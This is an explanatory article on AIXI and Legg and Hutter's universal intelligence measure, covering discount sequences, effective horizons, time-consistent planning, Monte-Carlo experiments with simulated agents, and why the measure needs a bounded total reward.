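# Discounting, horizon and bounded reward in AIXI and the universal intelligence measure

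## What are AIXI and the universal intelligence measure?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world it does not know. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it at the start of the 2000s to describe formally what the best possible artificial agent would do with unlimited computing power. The universal intelligence measure, which Hutter developed with Shane Legg, uses the same mathematics to give every agent, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, a single score for how well it does across all computable worlds.

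AIXI and the universal intelligence measure both add up rewards over time. An agent may run for a very long time or forever, so anyone using either one must decide how far ahead to count rewards and how to keep their sum finite.

### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment interact in cycles numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's only aim is to collect reward. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this framework reinforcement learning. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare it to animal training. The animal always wants treats, and the trainer can set almost any task by deciding what earns them.

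A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action if the agent randomises, for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history. The value V of the policy in that environment is its expected total reward, which is the average total reward over those histories, weighted by their probabilities.

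For example, in each cycle of Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads (0, 1 or 2) will show when two 50-cent coins land. It then observes the number of heads. A right guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Always guessing 1 therefore earns an average of 1/2 per cycle, always guessing 2 earns 1/4, and guessing at random earns 1/3. Over 100 cycles, the values (expected total rewards) of these strategies are 50, 25 and about 33. The ranking is the same however long the game lasts, but the values grow without limit as cycles are added.

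If the coins are biased and land heads with a probability p above 2/3, "always guess 2" becomes the best policy, because p² exceeds 2p(1 − p). An agent that doesn't know the bias must infer it from the tosses it sees. AIXI faces the same problem on a far larger scale, since it starts without knowing which of all computable environments it is in.

### The universal prior

An agent in that position needs an initial estimate of how likely each environment is. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes only that a program could calculate the environment's probabilities, and gives environments with shorter descriptions more initial weight. The outcomes may still be random. For example, a program can calculate that a coin lands heads with probability one half, even though it can't predict a series of tosses.

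The length of the shortest description goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x of zeros and ones,

K(x) = min { length of p in bits : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and p ranges over its programs. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a trillion, because nothing much shorter than the string itself will print it. Swapping U for another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program with which one machine can imitate the other. No program computes K exactly, though one can approach it from above by trying more and more programs for longer and longer. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter list all the computable ones in a fixed order and take the complexity of an environment's number in the list.

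The universal prior gives each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that needs 30 bits gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 20. The halving comes from the probability of producing a program by chance. If a fair coin toss determines each bit fed to U, a particular program of length l turns up with probability 2^(−l). Ray Solomonoff devised this prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

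The universal prior is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The prior allows the polynomial but gives it less weight than 2k, because the polynomial takes longer to write down. The prior penalizes complexity rather than difficulty, so an extremely complex environment has a tiny weight even if the agent earns the maximum reward whatever it does.

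AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of what happened under that environment. Suppose there were only two environments, the fair Two Coins Game and a rigged one in which both coins always land heads, and the fair game's description were 3 bits shorter (an invented figure). The weights start at 8 to 1 in favour of the fair game. Two heads then have a probability of 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3 and one head has 4/9, so the agent guesses 1. If either coin lands tails, the rigged game's weight drops to zero permanently. If both land heads, the fair game's weight falls to 8 × 1/4 = 2, against 1 for the rigged game. The probability of two heads is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2 and that of one head is 1/3, so the agent switches to guessing 2.

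Hutter calls the mixture of all environments under these weights ξ, the Greek letter xi, hence the name "AIXI". Building on a theorem of Solomonoff's, he argues that the predictions of ξ converge to those of the true environment if that environment is computable. The convergence holds along the history that actually occurs, and does not by itself ensure accurate predictions about what would have followed from actions the agent never took. Hutter names this as an obstacle to proving that AIXI's behaviour also converges.

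The blend ξ is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations and rewards can add up to less than 1. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* attributes the shortfall to programs that match the history so far and then produce no further output, so their weight doesn't count toward any continuation.

### AIXI's action rule

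Write x_k for the observation and reward of cycle k taken together, "past" for everything before cycle k, and m_k for the last cycle that the agent takes into account when it stands at cycle k. In cycle k AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{a_{m_k}} Σ_{x_{m_k}} (r_k + … + r_{m_k}) · ξ(x_k … x_{m_k} | past, a_k … a_{m_k})

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

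- ξ(…) is the probability of one particular run of observations and rewards, given the past and one particular run of actions.
- The bracket (r_k + … + r_{m_k}) adds up the rewards in that run.
- Each Σ takes the average over everything its cycle might bring.
- Each max picks the action with the highest average.
- The "arg max" at the far left returns the best first action itself, where a plain max would return the reward it can expect.

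Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent sees x_k before it chooses a_{k+1}, and can fit that choice to what it has seen. If all the maximisations came first, the agent would be committing to all its remaining actions in advance. Hutter stresses that the rule would be ordinary sequential decision theory if a known environment μ replaced ξ, which is the new part.

In the Two Coins Game, m_k doesn't affect the agent's choices once it knows the coins, since a guess has no effect on later tosses. It does affect the choice in another of Legg and Hutter's examples, where an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle k earns 2^(−k). At cycle 1, an agent that knows these rules and has m_1 = 1 compares 1/32 for resting with 0 for climbing, and rests.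 With m_1 = 2 it compares 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64 for resting twice with 0 + 1/4 for climbing and sliding, and climbs.

The rule is therefore incomplete until someone chooses m_k. It can be fixed, as when the agent has a known lifetime, or it can increase with k so that the agent always looks the same distance ahead. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. He does not know whether it may be a marginal detail, as long as m_k is large and simple to describe, or a central problem for planning in any AI system.

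AIXI has the highest expected reward under ξ, which is weaker than having the highest reward in every environment. Hutter gives two environments in which the first action determines whether all later rewards are 1 or all are 0. The action that leads to 1s in one environment leads to 0s in the other, so whichever action an agent takes first, it earns no later reward in one of them. AIXI is, however, Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

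### From an order relation to a score

Hutter also wanted to rank other agents. Let V^π_ξ(k … m_k | past) be the reward that policy π can expect, judged by ξ, from cycle k to cycle m_k after a given past. He calls π at least as intelligent as π′, and writes π ⪰ π′, if

V^π_ξ(k … m_k | past) ≥ V^π′_ξ(k … m_k | past) for every cycle k and every past.

AIXI maximises this quantity in every situation, so it ranks highest. However, the relation does not order two policies if one does better after some histories and the other does better after others.

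Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, orders every pair:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V^π_μ

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V^π_μ is the expected undiscounted sum of the rewards that π earns in μ over infinitely many cycles. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1 and each value is at most 1, so every score is between 0 and 1.

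Legg and Hutter say that they derived Υ from the order relation. A weighted sum of values in separate environments equals the value in the weighted mixture of those environments, so Υ(π) is in effect the left-hand side of Hutter's inequality at cycle 1, before anything has happened, with the last cycle extended to infinity and the environments restricted to E. Because Υ evaluates a policy only from the start, it gives each agent a single number. This also makes Υ more lenient, since a policy loses no score for acting foolishly after a history it never brings about, while the order relation counts this against it.

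Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to show that the score behaves sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its Υ is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of the actions that followed each observation and the rewards they received ranks higher. This learner still fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its action from one cycle to the next, and a version that remembers two cycles back ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter argue informally from typical performance rather than calculating Υ, which can't be computed exactly because K is uncomputable.

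Legg and Hutter also state that AIXI attains the maximum of Υ. This holds when AIXI plans over the same environments as Υ and maximises the same total reward, summed with no time limit. An AIXI with a finite m_k maximises a different quantity. With m_k = k, for example, it would never climb the slide.

Υ has no horizon parameter, but time still matters. Somebody chooses the horizon m_k in Hutter's version, whereas the environments in Legg and Hutter's version set the timing through their rewards. The Two Coins Game as described lies outside E because two right guesses take the total reward past 1. If a right guess in cycle k instead earns 2^(−k), the total can be at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the game belongs to E. "Always guess 1", "always guess 2" and random guessing then have the values 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3, in the same order as before. But half of the total available reward now depends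 on the first guess, and an agent that needs five cycles to spot a bias in the coins has only 1/32 of the total left to win.

### Three assumptions about size

Discussions of "bounded reward" in AIXI often run together three assumptions that do different work.

Hutter assumes that every reward lies between 0 and a fixed r_max, and Legg and Hutter assume that it lies between 0 and 1. The total reward can still grow without limit. In the original Two Coins Game, each reward stays within the bound, but always guessing 1 gives an expected total of k/2 after k cycles. Hutter keeps the sum finite by stopping it at cycle m_k, so the total is at most r_max times the number of cycles.

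A summable discount sequence is a property of the scoring rule. The scorer multiplies the reward of cycle k by a weight γ_k, choosing weights whose infinite sum is finite, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If each reward also stays below r_max, the weighted total cannot exceed r_max times the sum of the weights in any environment. Without a bound on each reward, the total can be infinite. For example, if the reward in cycle k is 4^k and the weight is 2^(−k), the weighted reward is 2^k and the sum diverges.

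Legg and Hutter restrict the set of environments, E, to those in which the total reward r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + … is at most 1 in every possible history. Since rewards are never negative, no single reward can exceed 1 either, and the sum is finite without discounting. This condition is stricter than requiring the expected total to be at most 1. For example, suppose an environment tosses a weighted coin once at the outset, and with probability 1/10 gives a reward of 1 in each of the first ten cycles and nothing afterwards, and otherwise never gives any reward. Its expected total is 1, but its actual total can be 10, so it does not belong to E.

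Removing the cap on single rewards while keeping a summable discount therefore changes a different part of the theory than allowing endless games with small, steady rewards.

### The measure's standing today

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It uses Υ, which it calls the "Legg-Hutter score", to give some basis to the idea of a continuum from human-level systems through superintelligence to AIXI. The report adds that the score is not meant literally, and it is hard to see how it could be, since neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

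Genewein and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. AIXI is incomputable and so falls outside the class of environments it reasons about. It therefore cannot treat itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, though they cite recent work that extends the theory to cover such cases. The choice of universal machine is harmless in the limit but may matter in practice. An average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that people want to be useful in this one. They also concede that the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI development. Two of the paper's fourteen authors, Legg and Hutter, originated the measure, so the paper is much better evidence of how they and their colleagues regard it than of how the wider field does.

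Genewein and colleagues refer readers to the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt for a full treatment, including the open problems. The treatment of time has changed little since Hutter's admission in 2003. Genewein and colleagues still list a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with computability and the universal prior. They also hold that there is no unique best way to trade off near and distant rewards in tasks without a fixed end.

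## How does a discount sequence set an agent's horizon?

A summable discount sequence can replace the last cycle m_k in AIXI's action rule. The agent then maximises the infinite sum γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …. It still has a horizon, because the weights of very distant cycles add up to very little, but one has to calculate it from the weights.

### Measuring the horizon

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the value of a stream of rewards from cycle k onwards as

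V_k = (1/Γ_k) · (γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …), where Γ_k = γ_k + γ_{k+1} + …

Dividing by the discount tail Γ_k makes the weights sum to 1, so V_k is a weighted average of future rewards and stays between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do. If the rewards are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of V_k. The division never changes which action is best at cycle k, because it scales every option equally, but it makes values at different ages comparable. Without it, the value of a steady reward of 1 would fall towards zero as the agent aged.

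If no reward exceeds 1, everything from cycle k + h onwards can contribute at most Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k to V_k. Hutter's effective horizon is the smallest h at which this share falls to half or less:

h_k = min { h ≥ 0 : Γ_{k+h} ≤ ½ Γ_k }

Suppose an agent must choose between two reward streams. The first gives a reward of 1 in each of the next h cycles and nothing afterwards, while the second gives nothing for h cycles and then 1 in every cycle forever. The agent prefers the second stream if h is shorter than the effective horizon, and the first if h is longer.

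Half is only a convention. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis about software for simulating agents like AIXI, uses a version with an adjustable share ε:

H_k(ε) = min { H : Γ_{k+H}/Γ_k ≤ ε }

This is how far ahead the agent must look to cover a proportion 1 − ε of the available return. Setting ε to 1/2 gives the half-weight horizon again, and setting it to 1/100 gives the distance that covers 99% of the weight.

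Hutter also defines a quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, which is the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if each cycle used as much as the current one. An agent with a quasi-horizon of 20 puts 1/20 of its remaining weight on the current reward. Hutter uses the quasi-horizon in his proofs about discounted and average reward. It usually grows in step with the effective horizon, but not always.

### Five discount sequences

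Hutter compares five kinds of discount. In the table below, ≈ marks an approximation that holds for large k. The last column gives the effective horizon of an agent at cycle 100, assuming a lifetime m of 1,000 cycles, a geometric γ of 0.95 and a power β of 1.5.

| Discount | γ_k | Γ_k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon | At cycle 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 | about 450 |
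| Geometric | γ^k, with γ < 1 | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1 − γ) | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 | 100 |
| Power | k^(−β), with β > 1 | ≈ k^(1−β)/(β − 1) | ≈ (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)·k | ≈ k/(β − 1) | about 300 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | ≈ 1/ln k | ≈ k² | ≈ k ln k | about 10,000 |

The geometric row follows from the formula for a geometric series. The tail is γ^k + γ^(k+1) + … = γ^k/(1 − γ), so

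Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k = γ^h

The share γ^h does not depend on the age k. It falls to half or less when h ≥ ln 2 / ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95 this gives 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5, so the effective horizon is 14 cycles, whether the agent is at cycle 1 or cycle 1,000,000. The quasi-horizon is 1/0.05 = 20. Hutter remarks that such an agent will not plan further than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. Most of the weight does lie within 20 cycles, but rewards more than 20 cycles ahead still count, and the agent has to look 90 cycles ahead to cover 99% of the weight.

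For the quadratic row, one can split each weight into a difference:

1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1)

When these differences are added up from cycle k onwards, each −1/(k + 1) cancels against the next term's +1/(k + 1), and only 1/k survives. So Γ_k = 1/k, and

Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k = k/(k + h)

This reaches half when h = k, so the horizon equals the agent's age, at 10 cycles in cycle 10 and 1,000 in cycle 1,000. A young quadratic agent is very short-sighted, since half of all its weight falls on cycle 1. Its horizon exceeds that of the geometric agent with γ = 0.95 only after cycle 14. The quadratic sequence also has a much heavier tail. At cycle 100 the agent must look 9,900 cycles ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, because k/(k + H) falls to 1/100 only at H = 99k.

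The other rows show how the horizon depends on the shape of the sequence. With a finite lifetime, the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. With a power discount, it grows in proportion to the agent's age, and the ratio of horizon to age is larger when β is closer to 1. The near-harmonic discount is only just summable (the harmonic sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is not), and its two measures of horizon differ widely. At cycle 100, the effective horizon is about 10,000 cycles and the quasi-horizon is only about 460.

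### Keeping to a plan

Suppose an agent plans its whole policy at cycle 1, then recalculates its best action at cycle 50. Under time-consistent discounting, the new calculation agrees with the old plan, except perhaps where two actions tie. What the agent has learned by cycle 50 gives it no reason to change the plan, because the plan already covered the history in which it learned those things. Only a change in the relative weights of future rewards can give it a reason.

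Any fixed sequence γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … passes this test. The reward of cycle 60 has weight γ_60 whether the agent is at cycle 1 or cycle 50, and dividing by Γ_50 instead of Γ_1 scales all the remaining weights equally. All five discounts in the table are therefore time-consistent, even those that make the agent more far-sighted over time.

An agent can change from short-sighted to far-sighted without changing how it weighs one cycle's reward against another's. With quadratic weights, the reward of cycle 2 counts for a third as much as that of cycle 1, while the reward of cycle 101 counts for 98% as much as that of cycle 100. At cycle 1, the agent puts very little weight on cycles 100 and 101, but it already trades one against the other at the rate it will use when it reaches them.

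Preferences can be inconsistent over time when a reward's weight depends on its delay instead of its date. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal. If a sum delayed by n days has weight 1/(1 + n), the $110 is at first worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

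A window that always covers the same number of cycles also ties the weights to delay, giving weight 1 to the next H cycles and 0 to everything after. In AIXI's action rule, this corresponds to m_k = k + H − 1. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a window with H = 2 works badly. In each cycle, the agent can move right and earn nothing, or move up, collect a single reward and never earn anything again. The reward for moving up is 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on.

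At cycle 1, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 in the next cycle, so it moves right, planning to move up next. At cycle 2, the window has shifted to include the 3/4 available in cycle 3, so the agent moves right again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent keeps moving right and never earns anything, even though each of its plans included collecting a reward.

Geometric discounting prevents this. With γ = 0.95, the agent plans to move up at the cycle k that maximises 0.95^k · k/(k + 1), which is cycle 4. It keeps to that plan and collects 4/5. A quadratic agent moves up at once for 1/2, because its discounted reward is 1/(k + 1)², which is largest at k = 1. If the same sequence of offers began at cycle 100 instead, the quadratic agent would wait for the seventh offer and collect 7/8. A consistent agent stops waiting when it planned to, but it isn't necessarily patient.

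Programs that play chess and similar games often use this kind of window too, since they search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't offer rewards that keep growing slightly as the player waits.

### Discounts that change with age

To cover all these cases, Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a separate list of weights for each age. At cycle k, the agent puts weight d_t^k on the reward r_t of cycle t, where the superscript k is a label, not a power. It then maximises the expected sum of d_t^k r_t over all t from k onwards. A fixed discount sequence is the special case in which d_t^k = γ_t at every age. A discount is "sliding" if d_t^k depends only on the delay t − k, as in the moving window and hyperbolic discounting.

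Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a discount is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for every t ≥ k

In other words, the weights at cycle k must equal the weights at cycle 1 multiplied by a single number. The moving window with H = 2 fails this condition because the reward of cycle 3 has weight 0 at cycle 1 and weight 1 at cycle 2, and no multiple of 0 is 1.

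Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant can't change which policy is best, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future cycles differs between two ages. One can then build an environment that offers a choice between a reward in one of these cycles and a reward in the other, with the rewards sized so that the agent prefers one at the earlier age and the other at the later age.

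The theorem also explains the special position of geometric discounting. If a discount is sliding, the weight of cycle t + 1 seen from cycle 2 equals the weight of cycle t seen from cycle 1, because the delay is the same. If it is also consistent, the weight of cycle t + 1 seen from cycle 2 equals α_2 times its weight seen from cycle 1. Putting these together,

d_t^1 = α_2 · d_{t+1}^1

so each weight is the previous one multiplied by 1/α_2. That is a geometric sequence with γ = 1/α_2. The economist Robert Strotz had reached the same conclusion in the 1950s for discounts that depend only on delay. A designer who wants consistency has to accept geometric weights or let the weighting of delays change with the agent's age.

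Small departures from consistency do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter measure the damage as regret, the value that the agent loses through its later changes of mind, judged by its weights at cycle 1. Let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights at ages j and k, over all cycles from the later age onwards. Then

regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

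where t is the first cycle by which the original best plan has at most ε of expected value left to collect. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a consistent discount at a large enough depth. The differences do accumulate, however. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the weights change by only δ in total at each step, and the regret still comes close to δ times the number of steps.

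### An agent that expects to change its mind

If an agent knows that its weights are inconsistent, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it should treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each cycle has one player, who chooses that cycle's action according to that cycle's weights.

In their example, the agent at cycle 1 gives weights 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards of cycles 1, 2 and 3. At cycle 2 it will give weights 3 and 1 to the rewards of cycles 2 and 3. It can take a reward of 4 at once and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2 × 4 = 8. Or it can take 1 and continue to cycle 2, where it must choose between two sequences:

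- A reward of 3 and then 0. The whole path (1, 3, 0) is worth 2 + 3 = 5 by the weights of cycle 1.
- A reward of 1 and then 3. The whole path (1, 1, 3) is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 by the weights of cycle 1.

An agent that assumes it will follow its own plan continues, expecting a value of 9. At cycle 2, however, it values the rewards 3 and 0 at 9, and the rewards 1 and 3 at only 6. It therefore takes the 3 and ends up with a path worth 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately, which is worth 8 by those weights.

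The foresighted agent reasons backwards from the last choice to the first. In game theory, a policy is a sub-game perfect equilibrium if no single cycle's player would want to deviate from it, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists even when the game never ends, if the sets of actions and observations are finite and the expected discounted value still to come shrinks to zero over time. They also show that such a policy can differ from any policy that maximises a single discounted sum, whatever the discount.

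Under this approach, the agent must know exactly how its weights will change, and there may be several equilibria of different value. In the game with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, an agent with a window of two cycles has one equilibrium in which it moves up whenever the cycle number is odd and another in which it moves up whenever the number is even. Both are stable because the agent prefers to wait if it expects to move up in the next cycle, and otherwise prefers to move up now. Moving up on odd cycles earns 1/2, and moving up on even cycles earns 2/3. The agent at cycle 1 can pick the better equilibrium by moving right, but there is no general rule for choosing. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounts.

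### Experiments with simulated agents

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested some of these predictions in AIXIjs, the software from Aslanides's thesis. It used AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start, to rule out learning as the cause of any change in behaviour.

The environment is a deterministic loop with two actions. One returns the agent to the start and gives an immediate reward of 4. The other moves it one step along and gives no reward until the sixth step in a row, which gives 1,000. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always steps along receives a total of 33,000, and one that settles for the immediate reward receives 792.

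The agents planned by Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of calculating all of them. Under geometric and hyperbolic discounting they looked 10 cycles ahead with 10,000 samples, and under power discounting 7 cycles ahead with 100,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues recorded the agent's plan in every cycle and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the action that the previous cycle's plan prescribed.

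| Discount | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Takes the immediate reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | Switches erratically | not given | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | Waits for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Waits for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Keeps planning to leave, never does | 792 | 200 |
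| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Takes the immediate reward | 792 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | Takes the immediate reward at first, later waits | 15,412 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agent weighted a reward n cycles away by 1/(1 + κn), so a larger κ made it more impatient. The text of the full paper reverses the far-sighted and short-sighted ranges of κ. The table follows the published extended abstract by Lamont and colleagues, which agrees with the formula.

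At κ = 1.8 the agent planned in every cycle to take the immediate reward once more and then walk the six steps to the large one. It took the immediate reward 200 times and never started the walk. Lattimore and Hutter's example shows the same endless postponement, but this agent collected a reward of 4 in each cycle.

A hand calculation at κ = 9 reproduces the pattern. Leaving at once is worth 1000/46 = 21.7, since the large reward is five cycles away. Taking 4 first and then leaving is worth 4 + 1000/55 = 22.2, and taking 4 twice before leaving is worth 20.0. The best plan is to wait one cycle and then leave, and because the weights depend only on delay, the same plan is best again in the next cycle.

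At κ = 1.8, however, the same formula gives 100 for leaving at once and 88.7 for leaving one cycle later, so an exact planner would leave immediately. The reported behaviour must therefore be partly due to the approximate search, or to a detail of the software that the published formula doesn't capture. Lamont and colleagues warn that later versions of AIXIjs may need different search settings to give the same result. The experiment illustrates how hyperbolic discounting can make an agent procrastinate, but the figure of 1.8 is a poor guide to which values of κ cause this in general.

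The power-discounting result needs similar caution. The agent took the immediate reward for about 100 cycles, then alternated between the two strategies with shorter and shorter stays at the start of the loop, and finally waited for the large reward every time. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing horizon. A reward five cycles away does gain weight, from 16% of a current reward's weight at cycle 1 to 95% at cycle 100. But even at 16%, the large reward of 1,000 is worth 160, while the immediate rewards in a seven-cycle window add up to 28 at most. An exact planner with these weights would go for the large reward from the first cycle, so the growing horizon can't fully explain the roughly 100 short-sighted cycles.

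The search depth also limits the experiment, because a search that always stops 7 or 10 cycles ahead is itself a moving window, whatever discount the agent applies inside it. Cutting off a geometric discount with γ = 0.5 after 10 cycles loses about a thousandth of the weight. With a power discount of β = 1.01, the first seven cycles hold less than 3% of the total weight, so the agent ignored nearly all of the future that its discount function was supposed to make it consider. Some of the recorded plans also ended with a return to the immediate reward because another large reward lay beyond the search depth.

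Lamont and colleagues tried only one value of β. Their test for inconsistency compares each action only with the plan from one cycle earlier, so it can miss a departure from an older plan. They chose this test because the deeper parts of a sampled plan are unreliable.

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) applied general discounting to larger problems, including Atari video games. They report that their time-consistent method, whose policy changes with time, outperformed an earlier hyperbolic method that used a single fixed policy.

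## Why does the intelligence measure require a bounded total reward?

Υ doesn't discount rewards, and it stays finite only because no environment in E can give more than 1 in total reward. If Legg and Hutter had required only that each reward lie between 0 and 1, the total could grow without limit and Υ could be infinite.

Without a bound on total reward, E would contain an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. A very short program can describe this environment. If the program took 20 bits (an invented figure), the environment's weight would be 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Every agent's value there is infinite, and multiplying it by that weight still gives infinity. No reward is negative, so no other term in the sum can offset this one. Υ is therefore infinite for AIXI, for Deep Blue and for an agent that acts at random, so all three get the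 same score.

Removing this one environment wouldn't help, because infinitely many others have the same effect. One gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, and another gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the tenth. The problem also arises in environments where skill matters. In the original Two Coins Game, always guessing 1 beats random guessing, but if the game never ends, both strategies have infinite total reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives this as the reason for bounding the total reward, which allows performances to be compared over unlimited time.

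If rewards could be negative, a value might not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1 forever. The running total alternates between −1 and 0, so it never converges.

### Two sums have to converge

Υ contains an inner sum, over the cycles of a single environment, and an outer sum, over all the environments.

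The weights meet the technical condition, stated in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), that their sum must be finite. No program that the machine U accepts is the beginning of another, so a series of coin tosses can produce at most one of them. The probabilities 2^(−length) of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1.

Even when every inner sum is finite, the outer sum can diverge. Suppose environment n gives a reward of 1 in each of its first 2^n cycles and then nothing. Describing it takes little more than describing n, which needs at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. Its weight is therefore at least some fixed fraction of 1/n², while its total reward is 2^n. Without that fraction, the product 2^n/n² is about 10 for n = 10, about 2,600 for n = 20 and over a million for n = 30. Υ is infinite again, although no agent can collect an infinite reward in any of these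 environments. A similar mismatch between weights and utilities causes problems for unbounded utility functions.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) says that one can solve the convergence problem by supposing that the agent has a finite life, or that the environment can provide only a finite total reward, or both. A common lifetime of T cycles does work, since no value can then exceed T. But a finite total in each environment fixes only the inner sum. The outer sum also needs a ceiling that is the same for all environments. If V^π_μ ≤ c for every μ, then

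Υ(π) ≤ c · Σ 2^(−K(μ)) ≤ c

so one ceiling is enough for both sums. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey that includes a short account of Υ, leaves c open and says only that the bound is there "for technical reasons". Choosing c = 1 costs almost nothing in generality. Dividing all rewards by c turns an environment with ceiling c into one with ceiling 1, and adds at most the few bits needed to describe c. This can change the weights by a limited factor, and so might reverse the order of two closely matched agents, but it can't make the sum diverge.

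Capping the expected total reward, instead of the total in every possible history, would also be enough for convergence. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) defines its bound in terms of the expected total.

### How Legg and Hutter arrived at the bound

Legg and Hutter arrive at the bound by asking how to compare an agent that earns high rewards from the start with one that explores first and earns more later. The standard answer is geometric discounting.

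Legg and Hutter object to geometric discounting for two reasons. First, each value of the discount factor γ sets a fixed effective horizon, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is sufficient for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and raising γ lengthens the horizon but still leaves it fixed. Second, geometric discounting gives a different measure for each value of γ, while they want a single definition of intelligence.

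They then consider quadratic discounting, with weights 1/k². Its horizon grows over time, so no one has to choose a single time scale for all tasks. They find the growing horizon appealing because people aged k years rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

However, Υ evaluates a policy only from cycle 1, when the horizon under quadratic discounting is shortest. With weights of 1/k², the first reward would carry 61% of the total weight, so the score would depend mostly on what an agent does before it has had time to learn.

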